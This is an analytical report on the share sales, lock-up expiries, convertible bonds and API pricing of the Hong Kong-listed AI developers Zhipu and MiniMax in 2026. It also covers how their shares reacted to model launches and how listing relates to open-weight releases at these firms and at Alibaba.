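The first lock-ups ended on 7 July at Zhipu and 8 July at MiniMax. They covered cornerstone investors, who agree to buy a large block of shares before a flotation opens to others. Chan (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* that the expiry freed for sale 25.7 million of Zhipu's 446 million shares, or 6%, and 150 million of MiniMax's 314 million, or 48%.

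Both share prices roughly halved in the two weeks to 12 June, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). The Hang Seng Tech index fell only 8.4% over the previous month, so the wider market explains little of the drop. Fear of the lock-ups ending explains Zhipu's fall poorly, because its shares climbed from HK$1,097 to a record HK$2,980 ten days later, when the expiry was even closer. It explains MiniMax's fall better, because nearly half of the company's shares were about to become saleable and the price did not recover.

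Both companies wanted to sell new shares in the same weeks, and a company that issues shares while its early investors are selling has to compete with them for buyers.

### Two share sales in July

Zhipu sold 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous close, to raise HK$31.4 billion for hardware and research. That price was the bottom of the HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 range it had offered, according to 东方财富网's *智谱通过配售发行1980万股H股* (2026).

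Even so, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 9% the next morning. Alibaba's had fallen by up to 10.5% after a placement with a smaller discount. By the same calculation as for Alibaba, the discount alone should have lowered Zhipu's share price by about 0.5%. Some of the rise probably reflected general enthusiasm, because the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX also rose 7.8% that day after announcing its own share sale. Investors had also been expecting Zhipu to sell new shares. Its shares had fallen 14.6% on the Monday of that week, and the announcement at least settled how many new shares there would be and at what price.

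MiniMax sold its shares a few days later on much worse terms. It issued 35.6 million shares at HK$268 each, according to its exchange filing of 14 July, and raised about HK$9.5 billion. The rest of the HK$16 billion it raised came from convertible bonds. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, reported that the money was for AI infrastructure and developing large models.

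| Sale | New shares | Price per share | Money raised | Increase in number of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, July | 19.8 million | HK$1,588 | HK$31.4 billion | 4.4% |
| MiniMax, July | 35.6 million | HK$268 | HK$9.5 billion | 11.4% |
| Zhipu, September | 22.0 million | HK$714 | HK$15.7 billion | 4.7% |
| Zhipu bonds, if holders convert them | 26.4 million | HK$892.50 | HK$23.5 billion | 5.4% |

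MiniMax raised HK$9.5 billion in July, less than a third as much as Zhipu, but its share count grew by more than twice the percentage that Zhipu's did. Six weeks earlier, MiniMax's shares had closed at about HK$841. At that price, it could have raised the same amount by issuing 11.3 million shares, which would have increased its share count by 3.6%.

The sale diluted founder Yan Junjie's control much less than it diluted the other owners' stakes. MiniMax sold only its listed class of shares and had about 81 million unlisted shares. If each unlisted share carries ten votes, the maximum, the holders of those shares had about 78% of the votes before the sale and 75% after it. Yan could therefore accept a low price without risking control of the company.

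MiniMax also had more reason than Zhipu to sell shares when it did. The HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) it raised would cover three and a half years of adjusted losses at the pace of early 2026. If those losses kept growing at the previous year's rate, the money would last only until about the end of 2027, not counting MiniMax's existing cash.

### What HK$31.4 billion costs at different share prices

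The table shows how many new shares Zhipu would have had to issue at other prices to raise the same amount as in July. The calculations start from 446 million existing shares.

| Price per share | New shares | Increase in number of shares | Stake left to existing owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$2,980 (record, 22 June) | 10.5 million | 2.4% | 97.7% |
| HK$1,588 (actual price) | 19.8 million | 4.4% | 95.7% |
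| HK$1,000 | 31.4 million | 7.0% | 93.4% |
| HK$714 (September sale) | 44.0 million | 9.9% | 91.0% |
| HK$329.40 (24 November) | 95.3 million | 21.4% | 82.4% |
| HK$116.20 (flotation, January) | 270.2 million | 60.6% | 62.3% |

Zhipu's share counts rule out a share split, which would make these prices misleading. The 446 million shares in early July plus those issued in the two placements equal, within rounding, the 487.6 million in the November return. Zhipu's loss per share for the first half of the year implies an average of about 443 million shares.

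The high share price mattered because, at the flotation price, Zhipu would have had to sell more than a third of the company to raise this sum (bottom row). Its existing owners would probably have refused.

By 24 November, investors who bought Zhipu's shares in the July sale had lost 79% of their money. The shares they had bought for HK$31.4 billion were worth HK$6.5 billion. If the November price was closer to the shares' true value, Zhipu could waste nearly four-fifths of the money without leaving its earlier owners worse off, because the July buyers overpaid by that much. Polk and Sapienza's work on overpriced shares suggests that managers in this position will fund weaker projects. It is too early to tell whether Zhipu has done so, and the November price may also be wrong.

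### The September sale and the bonds due in 2027

Two months later Zhipu sold shares again. It announced the sale over the weekend of 12 September and completed it on 16 September, according to 智通财经's *智谱(02513)完成发行合共2196.5万股新H股及本金总额201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026). This time its share price had been falling, from HK$1,195 on 31 August to HK$793 on 11 September.

The HK$714 price was 10% below the last close and 19.95% below the average of the previous five days, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026). This was almost the lowest price Zhipu could set, because Hong Kong's rules normally forbid a discount of 20% or more to the higher of those two prices when a company sells shares under a general permission from its shareholders. Zhipu's shareholders had approved new issues on 22 June, the day the shares reached their record high.

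信報's *智譜傳配股及發可換債券共籌391億* reports that Zhipu listed four uses for the money: research and computing, business expansion, investments and possible acquisitions, and improving its mix of debt and equity. The list is broad enough to allow almost any spending, and it gives no amount for computing that shareholders could compare with what Zhipu actually spends.

Zhipu's three issues since July had raised the equivalent of about 60 billion yuan, enough to cover 14 years of operating losses at the first-half pace. It must therefore have planned to spend far more, or decided to sell while investors were still buying, or both. In August it said it was training a larger model that would handle longer inputs and work with images and other media as well as text, which could take a great deal of computing. Sixty billion yuan is about three-quarters of Tencent's capital spending in the September quarter.

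Selling early turned out well for Zhipu's existing owners, because the share price had more than halved again by late November. That doesn't show that the managers expected the fall, since they may just have wanted the protection that Stein saw in cash reserves.

The bonds limit how freely Zhipu can spend that reserve. They have a face value of 20.14 billion yuan and pay no interest. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 a share or take their money back when the bonds fall due in 2027. Investors accept these terms because they profit if the share price rises above HK$892.50. If it stays below that, they will want repayment in cash.

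On 24 November, the shares that bondholders could get by converting were worth about HK$8.7 billion, while Zhipu owed them about HK$23.5 billion. The share price would have to rise to 2.7 times its level that day before they would gain by converting. If they don't convert, Zhipu must repay 20.14 billion yuan, a third of what it raised between July and September. If it still has all the money it raised then, it can repay the bonds and keep about 40 billion yuan for computing and research. If it has already spent the money on equipment that takes years to earn back its cost, it will have to borrow or sell more shares. Raising the repayment at HK$329.40 a share would take about 71 million new shares, nearly three times as many as conversion would create.

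A low share price could therefore reduce Zhipu's spending in 2027 even if its managers ignored public opinion of the company. MiniMax has convertible bonds too, but they are worth much less, about HK$6.5 billion.

The planned Shanghai listings would give both companies another place to sell shares. But Zhipu would have to increase its share count by about a fifth to raise another HK$31.4 billion at its late-November price. It would do better to wait for the price to recover, as long as it can complete the listing before it needs money for the bonds.

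### Why Zhipu raised its prices and MiniMax cut them

Zhipu and MiniMax sold similar services but moved their prices in opposite directions. Zhipu raised prices when it launched GLM-5 and again with GLM-5.1. MiniMax halved the price of its M3 model a week after launch.

Shareholder pressure is a weak explanation because it can be made to fit both decisions. Zhipu's investors might have wanted better margins and MiniMax's faster growth, as in Aghion and Stein's account of companies that follow investors' changing preferences. Zhipu highlighted its API margin to investors when it reported results. But its board secretary, Xiao Lei, told them that the change in its sources of revenue mattered more than the rate of revenue growth, according to 东方财富网. Neither statement shows that investors had asked for higher prices several months earlier.

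A shortage of computing better explains Zhipu's price increases. 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) reports that customers' use of its models rose more than 40-fold from the start of the year, while the cost of processing each token fell by 80%. Forty times as many tokens at a fifth of the cost each would make the bill for running the models about eight times as large. A company that cannot add computing as fast as use grows, whether listed or private, has to turn customers away, slow the service down or charge more.

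The API's margin also suggests that Zhipu was not trying to maximize its profit from each customer. If a service breaks even and its costs then fall by 80%, its margin rises to 80% at unchanged prices. Zhipu's API roughly broke even in early 2025 but earned a margin of only 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Part of the saving may have come too late in the half-year to be reflected in that margin. Newer models may also have cost more to run, and some of the saving may have gone to customers through cheaper plans and models.

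Competition best explains why MiniMax cut the price of M3. The company's shareholders and computing costs probably changed little in the week after the launch, but in that time it could learn how many customers were willing to pay the original price. MiniMax might instead have planned the cut from the start as a promotion, but that would also have been a way to compete for users.

Halving M3's price was expensive for MiniMax unless the model was unusually cheap to run. At the company's average gross margin of 18%, every $100 of sales cost it about $82 to provide. At half the price, it would receive $50 for the same work and lose $32. A company short of computing power has little reason to attract more customers at a loss, so a shortage is unlikely to explain the cut. MiniMax could bear such losses only while investors kept supplying money, whether through a stock exchange or privately.

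Private companies can also charge low prices. In September, DeepSeek, then still private, released a low-priced model that now財經 described as a blow to Zhipu and other rivals. Zhipu's shares fell by about 10% on 10 September, and it agreed its second placement two days later. If it could have applied the same 10% discount to the average price of the previous five days, it would have issued about 19.5 million shares instead of 22 million. DeepSeek's pricing may therefore have reduced existing shareholders' stake in Zhipu within days, in addition to taking any customers.

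## How shares react to model launches and whether launches have sped up

Zhipu's shares rose 32.8% on the first trading day after it launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two weeks earlier, MiniMax's shares had fallen almost 16% on the day it launched M3. If launches usually raised the share price, a listed company would have a reason to launch more often, especially before selling shares. Several launches in 2026 coincided with large rises, but Zhipu and MiniMax did not release new generations of models noticeably faster than their private rivals.

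### How to measure a launch-day reaction

To calculate an abnormal return, researchers subtract the return they would have expected without the launch:

abnormal return = share's return − (*a* + *b* × market's return)

Here *b* is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *a* is its usual daily gain when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a period of trading that ends some weeks before the launch, so that rumours about it don't affect the estimates. If *a* is 0.1%, *b* is 1.5 and the market rises 2%, the expected return is 3.1%, so a share that rises 10% has an abnormal return of 6.9%. To cover several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns.

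This works badly for newly listed companies. Zhipu had traded for about 25 days when it launched GLM-5, and its share price had more than doubled in that time. If *a* were estimated from those days, a gain of more than 3% a day would count as normal. For Zhipu and MiniMax, it is safer to subtract the index's move from the share's, which means setting *a* to zero and *b* to one.

Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech index on 8 June (Caixin Global, 2026), so their abnormal returns from that date, like Tencent's, look slightly smaller than they are.

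### Launches by Zhipu and MiniMax in 2026

The table shows the change in share price on the first full trading day after each launch, except for M3, where it shows the change on launch day.

| Model | Trading day | Share move | Hang Seng Tech index | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 12 February | +29% | – | Zhipu raised its prices |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April | +16.2% | – | Zhipu raised its prices again |
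| M3 (MiniMax) | 1 June | almost −16% | – | Plan for a Shanghai listing; new billing method |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 15 June | +32.8% | +1.3% | US order on leading American models |
| GLM-5.4 (Zhipu) | 24 November | −6.2% | −1.2% | Rally in AI shares abroad |
| M4 (MiniMax) | 4 December | over +17% | −1.4% | Shares rose 19% the day before, on rumours |

The six moves average a gain of about 12%, but they vary so widely that an average this far from zero would arise about one time in five even if launches had no effect.

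Both companies' shares also move a lot without a launch. Zhipu's shares fell by more than 11% during trading on 25 November (东方财富网, *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%*, 2026). Two days later they were up 19.6% shortly before the close (每日经济新闻, *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%*, 2026). If a share's daily moves have a standard deviation of 10%, a launch has to move the price by about 20% to stand out. By that measure, the GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 launches would stand out, but the GLM-5.1 launch would not.

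GLM-5 is the simplest case. Lv (2026), in *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*, reported that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42% before closing 29% higher at HK$402. But Zhipu also raised its prices with the launch, which may have pleased investors too.

The same problem is clearer with GLM-5.1. Zhipu charged roughly 8% to 17% more for it than for older models, according to AllMind's *Zhipu shares jump on second AI price hike this year*. MiniMax's shares rose 5.6% that day, even though the launch was Zhipu's. If the whole sector rose by that much, Zhipu's own gain was nearer 11% than 16%, and some of that must have come from the higher prices.

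The fall in MiniMax's shares at M3's launch does not necessarily mean investors disliked the model, because the launch coincided with bad news for shareholders. *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese 'AI Tiger' Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai* (Liu, 2026) linked the fall to MiniMax's announcement that it was preparing a second listing, which would mean issuing new shares. On the same day, MiniMax began charging customers by the token instead of by the request. Users complained that their monthly limits ran out much faster, and the company apologised that evening, gmt8press reported.

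MiniMax announced M4 on the evening of 3 December, after the market had closed, but its shares had already risen 19% that day. 信報's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片* linked to a report that a social media post had set off speculation about a new model. Measuring only the 4 December return would miss half of the reaction. Over the two days, the shares gained about 39% while the index lost 2%, an abnormal return of roughly 41%.

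Timing within the day also matters. On 4 December MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48%, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), and closed up about 17%. Anyone who bought at the peak was down about a fifth by the close.

Zhipu's coding subscribers could use GLM-5.4 from about midday on Monday 23 November, several hours before the company announced it. On Tuesday Zhipu's shares rose 15% in early trading but closed down 6.2%, even though AI shares were rising around the world. *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？* (张, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about Zhipu's losses, competition from other developers, and the shares that early investors will be free to sell in January. Investors may also have been waiting for a better model. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's managers expected to release GLM-5.5, which is about four times as large, in December.

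The effect of Qwen launches on Alibaba's share price is much harder to test in this way, because the company is so large. A new model that added HK$50 billion to its developer's value would have raised Zhipu's share price by about 10% in mid-June, but Alibaba's by only about 2% in August. Alibaba's shares often move that much in a day. MiniMax had adapted M4 to run on chips from Alibaba's T-Head unit, which was presumably good news for T-Head, but Alibaba's shares fell 2.8% on 4 December, 金融界 reported. Alibaba's managers therefore have little reason to time a Qwen launch for the sake of the share price.

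### GLM-5.2 and the American order

Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June. On Monday its shares rose by as much as 48% and closed up 32.8% at HK$1,457. Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the American developer Anthropic had abruptly suspended access to its leading models shortly before the announcement, citing a US government export control directive. Customers outside the United States who relied on those models needed a replacement, and Zhipu was offering a coding subscription at a tenth of the price.

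The wider market explains almost none of the gain. The Hang Seng Tech index rose 1.28% that day, so the abnormal return is about 31.5% if *b* is one. Even if Zhipu's shares usually moved three times as much as the index, the abnormal return would be about 29%.

MiniMax is a better comparison because the American order could help any Chinese developer. Its shares rose by more than 7% on the same day without a launch, and subtracting that leaves about 25 percentage points of Zhipu's gain. This figure may overstate the effect of GLM-5.2, since the order probably helped Zhipu more than MiniMax. Programmers were among the main users of the American models, and Zhipu sells mainly to programmers. The figure may also understate the effect if a strong new rival held back MiniMax's shares. The two events also reinforced each other, because a good Chinese coding model was worth more in a week when customers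 were looking for one. That part of the gain can't be divided between them.

Zhipu's shares had also roughly halved in the two weeks before the launch. At HK$1,457 they were still well below their late-May high of HK$1,993, so part of the rise may have been a rebound that would have happened anyway. According to headlines collected by 每日经济新闻's *MINIMAX-W港股涨超10%* (2026), the shares had risen by more than 30% on 22 May during a general rally in AI shares, so a gain as large as the one on 15 June was possible without a flagship launch.

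The measured share reaction depends even more on the choice of dates than on the choice of yardstick. Willison (2026) noted that Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 to coding subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. On 15 June, Zhipu told shareholders that it expected the model to increase use of its API, according to gmt8press' *ZhiPu (02513.HK) has launched its latest flagship model GLM-5.2* (2026). The 12.6% rise that Caixin linked to the release came later that week. On another day, the shares rose 22.5% after the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 among the best open-weight models.

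The shares closed at HK$2,410 on 22 June, 120% above their level on 12 June. A researcher could report a gain of 33% or 120% for the same launch, depending on when they stopped measuring.

The longer period includes more unrelated news. Beijing announced measures to spread the use of AI and planned to ease listing rules for AI companies, and both contributed to the rally, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026). JPMorgan's analysts responded to GLM-5.2 itself by raising their forecasts of Zhipu's yearly revenue for 2026 to 2030 by 7% to 16%, the South China Morning Post reported. Profits can grow faster than revenue, but an increase of that size does not easily explain why the share price more than doubled. By late November, the shares traded at less than a third of their price before the launch.

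### What published studies found

Several studies measure how share prices reacted to the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek was not publicly traded, so the studies cover its customers, suppliers and rivals.

*Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (Li, 2025) examined 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China, using 120 trading days to estimate their expected returns. From the launch to ten trading days later, their shares had an average abnormal return (the actual return minus the expected one) of 5.9%. Over 20 days, the abnormal return was 28.7% for companies that supply computing and −1.4% for those that sell AI applications.

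These results depend heavily on the index. When Li replaced the CSI 300, an index of large companies, with the CSI 1000, which covers smaller ones, the 5.9% fell to 1.1%. From ten days before the launch to ten days after, a 4.6% gain became a 3.2% loss. Li still considered the main conclusion robust. The study also treats each company's result on each day as a separate observation, so 152 companies become 1,672 observations over eleven days. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

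American companies that use AI gained from the launch of R1, while its competitors lost. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that companies that had often discussed generative AI with investors did about 1.2 percentage points better in the days after the launch than those that had not. Developers of AI models and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. The benefit to users was larger in China.

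*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 launch dates from American developers and DeepSeek. Around those dates, American companies whose shares are most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive ones. The paper lists R1 twice, for its launch and for 27 January, when the American market reacted. Choosing a date because share prices moved on it makes the study more likely to find a reaction.

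Moonshot, a private Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 35.1%, MiniMax's 17.1% and Alibaba's 0.7%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Taboga suggests that Alibaba was less exposed because it has other businesses and its own customers and data centres.

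Taboga did not adjust these figures for the market and does not claim that K3 caused the falls. Chip shares were already dropping, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. A rival's launch doesn't always lower a company's share price. Zhipu's shares were up 7% on the morning after MiniMax announced M4. This may be because M4 ran well on Chinese chips, which eased worries about computing power for both companies.

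If K3 did cause much of the fall, Zhipu's managers saw within two days how much falling behind could cost their shareholders. A private developer also loses customers when a rival launches a better model, but its owners don't see their shares lose a third of their value that week.

### Have launches sped up?

Developers release many small updates and variants, so the table counts a model only if it was the first in the company's main family of language models with a new whole version number. For example, it counts Kimi K3 but not K3.1. The year before listing runs from January 2025 to early January 2026, and the period since then covers the eleven months to 4 December 2026. The table uses the same dates for the private companies.

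| Company | Status | Year before January 2026 listings | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Listed | 0 | 1 (GLM-5) |
| MiniMax | Listed | 2 (M1, M2) | 2 (M3, M4) |
| DeepSeek | Private | 1 (R1) | 1 (V4) |
| Moonshot | Private | 1 (K2) | 1 (K3) |
| ByteDance | Private | 0 | at least 1 (Seed 2.0) |

Zhipu and MiniMax together went from two launches to three, as did the three private companies. The average increase was half a launch per newly listed company and a third of a launch per private one. That difference is far too small to mean anything, and a single change in what is counted would reverse it. For example, MiniMax released MiniMax-01 in January 2025, and counting that model would show a decline in MiniMax's launches.

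The rule's main weakness is that companies choose their own version numbers. GLM-5.4, for example, could have been called GLM-6. According to 张, it keeps GLM-5's roughly 750 billion parameters but runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each answer passes through 106 layers. Zhipu avoided the cost of training a new model from scratch, but each answer takes more computing.

Listing would be most likely to affect small updates, since *Going Public* predicts more frequent but less risky innovation after a company lists. Zhipu's updates fit this only loosely. It went from GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 in four months, then took more than five to reach GLM-5.4. Moonshot also released a small update while still private, following K3 with K3.1 by November. 张 says the whole industry's cycle has shortened from months to weeks, and two companies' listings cannot have caused a change that affects everyone.

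MiniMax's year also suggests that shareholders can do little to speed up a launch. At the end of August, Huatai Securities expected the company to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in September or October, according to 金融界's report on MiniMax's results. MiniMax released M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, in December. In the meantime its share price fell by about 65%, from HK$320 to HK$111, which gave its managers a strong reason to launch sooner if they could. The most likely obstacle was computing power. M4 is more than six times as large as M3, and 财新网 described market worries that Chinese developers were short of chips.

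### Launches before lock-up expiries and share sales

Some launches came at convenient times for shareholders. MiniMax launched M3 five weeks before its first lock-up ended and six weeks before it sold new shares. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 less than four weeks before one of its lock-ups ended, and by 24 June it was considering a share sale worth billions of dollars. GLM-5.5 is planned for December, shortly before a lock-up on nearly 40% of Zhipu's shares ends on 8 January 2027.

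Such coincidences are hard to avoid because Zhipu had many important dates in 2026. It published results in March and August, a lock-up ended in July, and it sold shares in July and September. About 64% of the days between its listing and 4 December fell within the 60 days before one of those dates or the January lock-up, as did three of the four Zhipu launches in the table. If Zhipu had chosen its launch dates at random, at least three of the four would have fallen in those periods more than half the time.

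A launch shortly before a share sale would not prove intent even if the pattern were stronger. The launch may have raised the price, and managers may only then have decided to sell, which fits what Zhipu did in June. A cautious company also has a legal reason to announce an important model before it sells shares, so that it doesn't withhold information from buyers. Developers also often launch when training ends or when a rival is about to launch.

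Zhipu's managers cared about the share price in November. On the 10th, less than two weeks before launching GLM-5.4, they announced a plan to buy back up to HK$4 billion of shares. They therefore had a motive to time the launch to help the share price, but the buyback is not evidence that they moved the date.

Better evidence would be a finished model that a company held back until just before a share sale, or an unfinished one that it rushed out. Zhipu's staged launches are weak evidence that shareholder pressure leads to rushed releases. Zhipu offered GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.4 to coding subscribers first and left the API and the weights for later, so it could announce each model before everyone could use it. But Moonshot also announced Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, and it had no public shareholders.

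## Whether listing encourages or discourages open-weight releases

Zhipu and MiniMax began charging for their newest models in November and December 2026 while promising to publish the weights later. Once weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without paying its developer and, if the licence allows, charge others to use it. A listed company still has a reason to publish them, because downloads and rankings bring publicity and investors can follow them daily, whereas companies listed in Hong Kong publish accounts only twice a year.

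Suppose a fraction *s* of a developer's customers move to other hosts after it publishes the weights, while publicity raises total demand for the model by a fraction *g*. The developer's sales are multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*), so they grow only if

*g* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

If a fifth of customers leave, demand has to grow by a quarter to make up for it, and if half leave, it has to double.

A share sale can outweigh that arithmetic. Zhipu's July sale raised HK$31.4 billion at HK$1,588 a share. If its open models had accounted for 5% of that price (an invented figure), Zhipu would have had to sell about a million more shares, worth about HK$1.6 billion, to raise the same sum without them. Its API revenue for the first half of the year was less than HK$1 billion. A private company gains in the same way if publicity lifts its valuation before a funding round, so this motive for releasing open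 models depends more on raising money than on being listed.

### Which flagships are open

| Model | Developer's status | Paid launch in 2026 | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Listed | August | Public; planned for a week after launch | Alibaba's own, with a $50 million threshold |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Listed | 16 November | Closed | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Listed | 13 June | Public after 3 days | MIT |
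| GLM-5.4 (Zhipu) | Listed | 23 November | Promised after safety work | – |
| M4 (MiniMax) | Listed | 3 December | Promised within weeks, after safety tests | – |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Private | – | Public | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Private | 16 July | Public; promised within 11 days | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Private | 23 October | Public after 12 days | Described as open |

The MIT licence is among the least restrictive in software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

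Even the most open of these companies withhold details of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully documented the data used. A competitor can therefore run a published model but would struggle to use it to train the next one.

Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are less prominent in open-weight releases. None of their models appears in the timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture given at Harvard in October. The timeline is selective and also omits DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, so a company's absence does not mean that it releases nothing. Tencent and Baidu are listed and ByteDance is private, but all three have large businesses besides AI.

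DeepSeek may also become more selective about releasing weights. It had set safety conditions for releasing those of its most capable model, according to a TechNode report published the same day as the site's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

### Alibaba's changes of policy

Alibaba has been listed since 2014, but it has changed its mind about releasing flagship weights three times since the spring of 2025. In April 2025 it released the weights of its Qwen3 family, including a model with 235 billion parameters. Later that year it kept the much larger Qwen3-Max closed but released the weights of a related model that also handles images, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*. Its top models stayed closed up to and including Qwen3.7-Max, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported.

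In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it would open a Max-series model, Qwen3.8-Max, for the first time, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max but kept the weights closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Alibaba promised to open the small and mid-sized Qwen4 models one after another, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, and it released the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, by 4 December.

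Alibaba was listed throughout, so listing alone cannot explain these changes, but a change in what it needed from shareholders might. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max in the same month that it sold HK$80 billion of new shares. It closed Qwen4-Max in the same week that its finance chief stressed return on capital and its chief executive gave a date for positive cash flow. This is how a company would behave if it wanted publicity before a share sale and revenue afterwards.

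Competition is a simpler explanation for Alibaba's August release. In July, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to open its weights. Forkast described Alibaba's release as following that example. Alibaba's managers also had little reason to give a model away just to help the placement, because a Qwen launch can move the company's share price only slightly.

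Alibaba's licence also limited what it gave away. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. For the Max model, companies that reach a $50 million threshold must either buy access through Alibaba's cloud or negotiate a paid licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Alibaba could therefore advertise an open flagship and still charge the customers most able to pay.

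Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed but charged less for it than for Qwen3.8-Max. The older model cost $2.00 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50, which is 25% less. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters, but Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of them for each token and Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). That is also a 25% reduction, so if the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to the parameters it uses, Alibaba passed on the saving and kept about the same margin.

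Alibaba may still have wanted to stop others from selling Qwen4-Max more cheaply. MiniMax, which expects to publish M4 within weeks, charges $0.80 and $3.10 for a model that uses 66 billion parameters per token, only slightly fewer than Qwen4-Max. MiniMax may have lower costs than Alibaba or need customers more.

Qwen4-Max would also have brought Alibaba less publicity as an open model than Qwen3.8-Max did. Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the sixteen benchmarks in Alibaba's own launch post, and as an open model it might have ranked below Kimi K3.1, whose weights were already public. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

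### Zhipu and MiniMax before and after listing

MiniMax and Zhipu both published leading models before they had public shareholders. Lambert's timeline includes MiniMax-M1 in June 2025 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July, about half a year before the companies listed in Hong Kong.

Some Chinese AI companies may have released open-weight models partly to attract investors. In April 2025, three months before it released GLM-4.5, Zhipu began preparing for a Shanghai listing. A company with little revenue can use a widely downloaded model to persuade investors that its technology is good.

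Zhipu kept releasing open weights after it listed, which suggests that publicity for the flotation was not its main reason for doing so. It published GLM-5 in February 2026, a month after listing, then GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Five months after listing, it was still using the MIT licence for its flagship. It also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at launch, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

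MiniMax released more kinds of open model after it listed. On 31 July 2026 it released H3, its first open model for generating media, which works with text, images, audio and video, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线*. In October it released the weights of M3.1 Flash, a language model with 428 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

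This shows that listing does not quickly stop a company from publishing weights, though publicity could still be the motive. Both companies sold new shares in July, Zhipu sold more in September, and both were preparing to list in Shanghai. Neither has gone long as a listed company without expecting to raise more money from investors.

Zhipu's next flagship may be more informative. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that Zhipu, in its November notice, said it planned to publish GLM-5.4's weights responsibly and to follow soon with a significantly larger model. The notice included no promise to publish the larger model's weights. If Zhipu publishes GLM-5.4 but keeps the larger model closed, it will have adopted Alibaba's policy of selling the strongest model and giving away a weaker one.

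### The gap between selling a model and publishing it

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can earn some revenue from the model before anyone else can offer it. Zhipu sold GLM-5.2 for three days before publishing the weights, and replaced it with GLM-5.3 after about two months. Zhipu was therefore the only seller for about 5% of GLM-5.2's time as the flagship. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also went to subscribers first, with the weights to follow.

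The gap was longer for GLM-5.4. On 23 November Willison found that outsiders could use it only through a coding subscription, and quoted Zhipu's plan to publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening". On 2 December Zhipu opened the API, and the French developer Mistral began offering GLM-5.4 on its own European cloud. Mistral describes the outside models it offers as open-weight, so Zhipu may have published the weights that day, nine days after the launch. It may instead have given Mistral a private copy.

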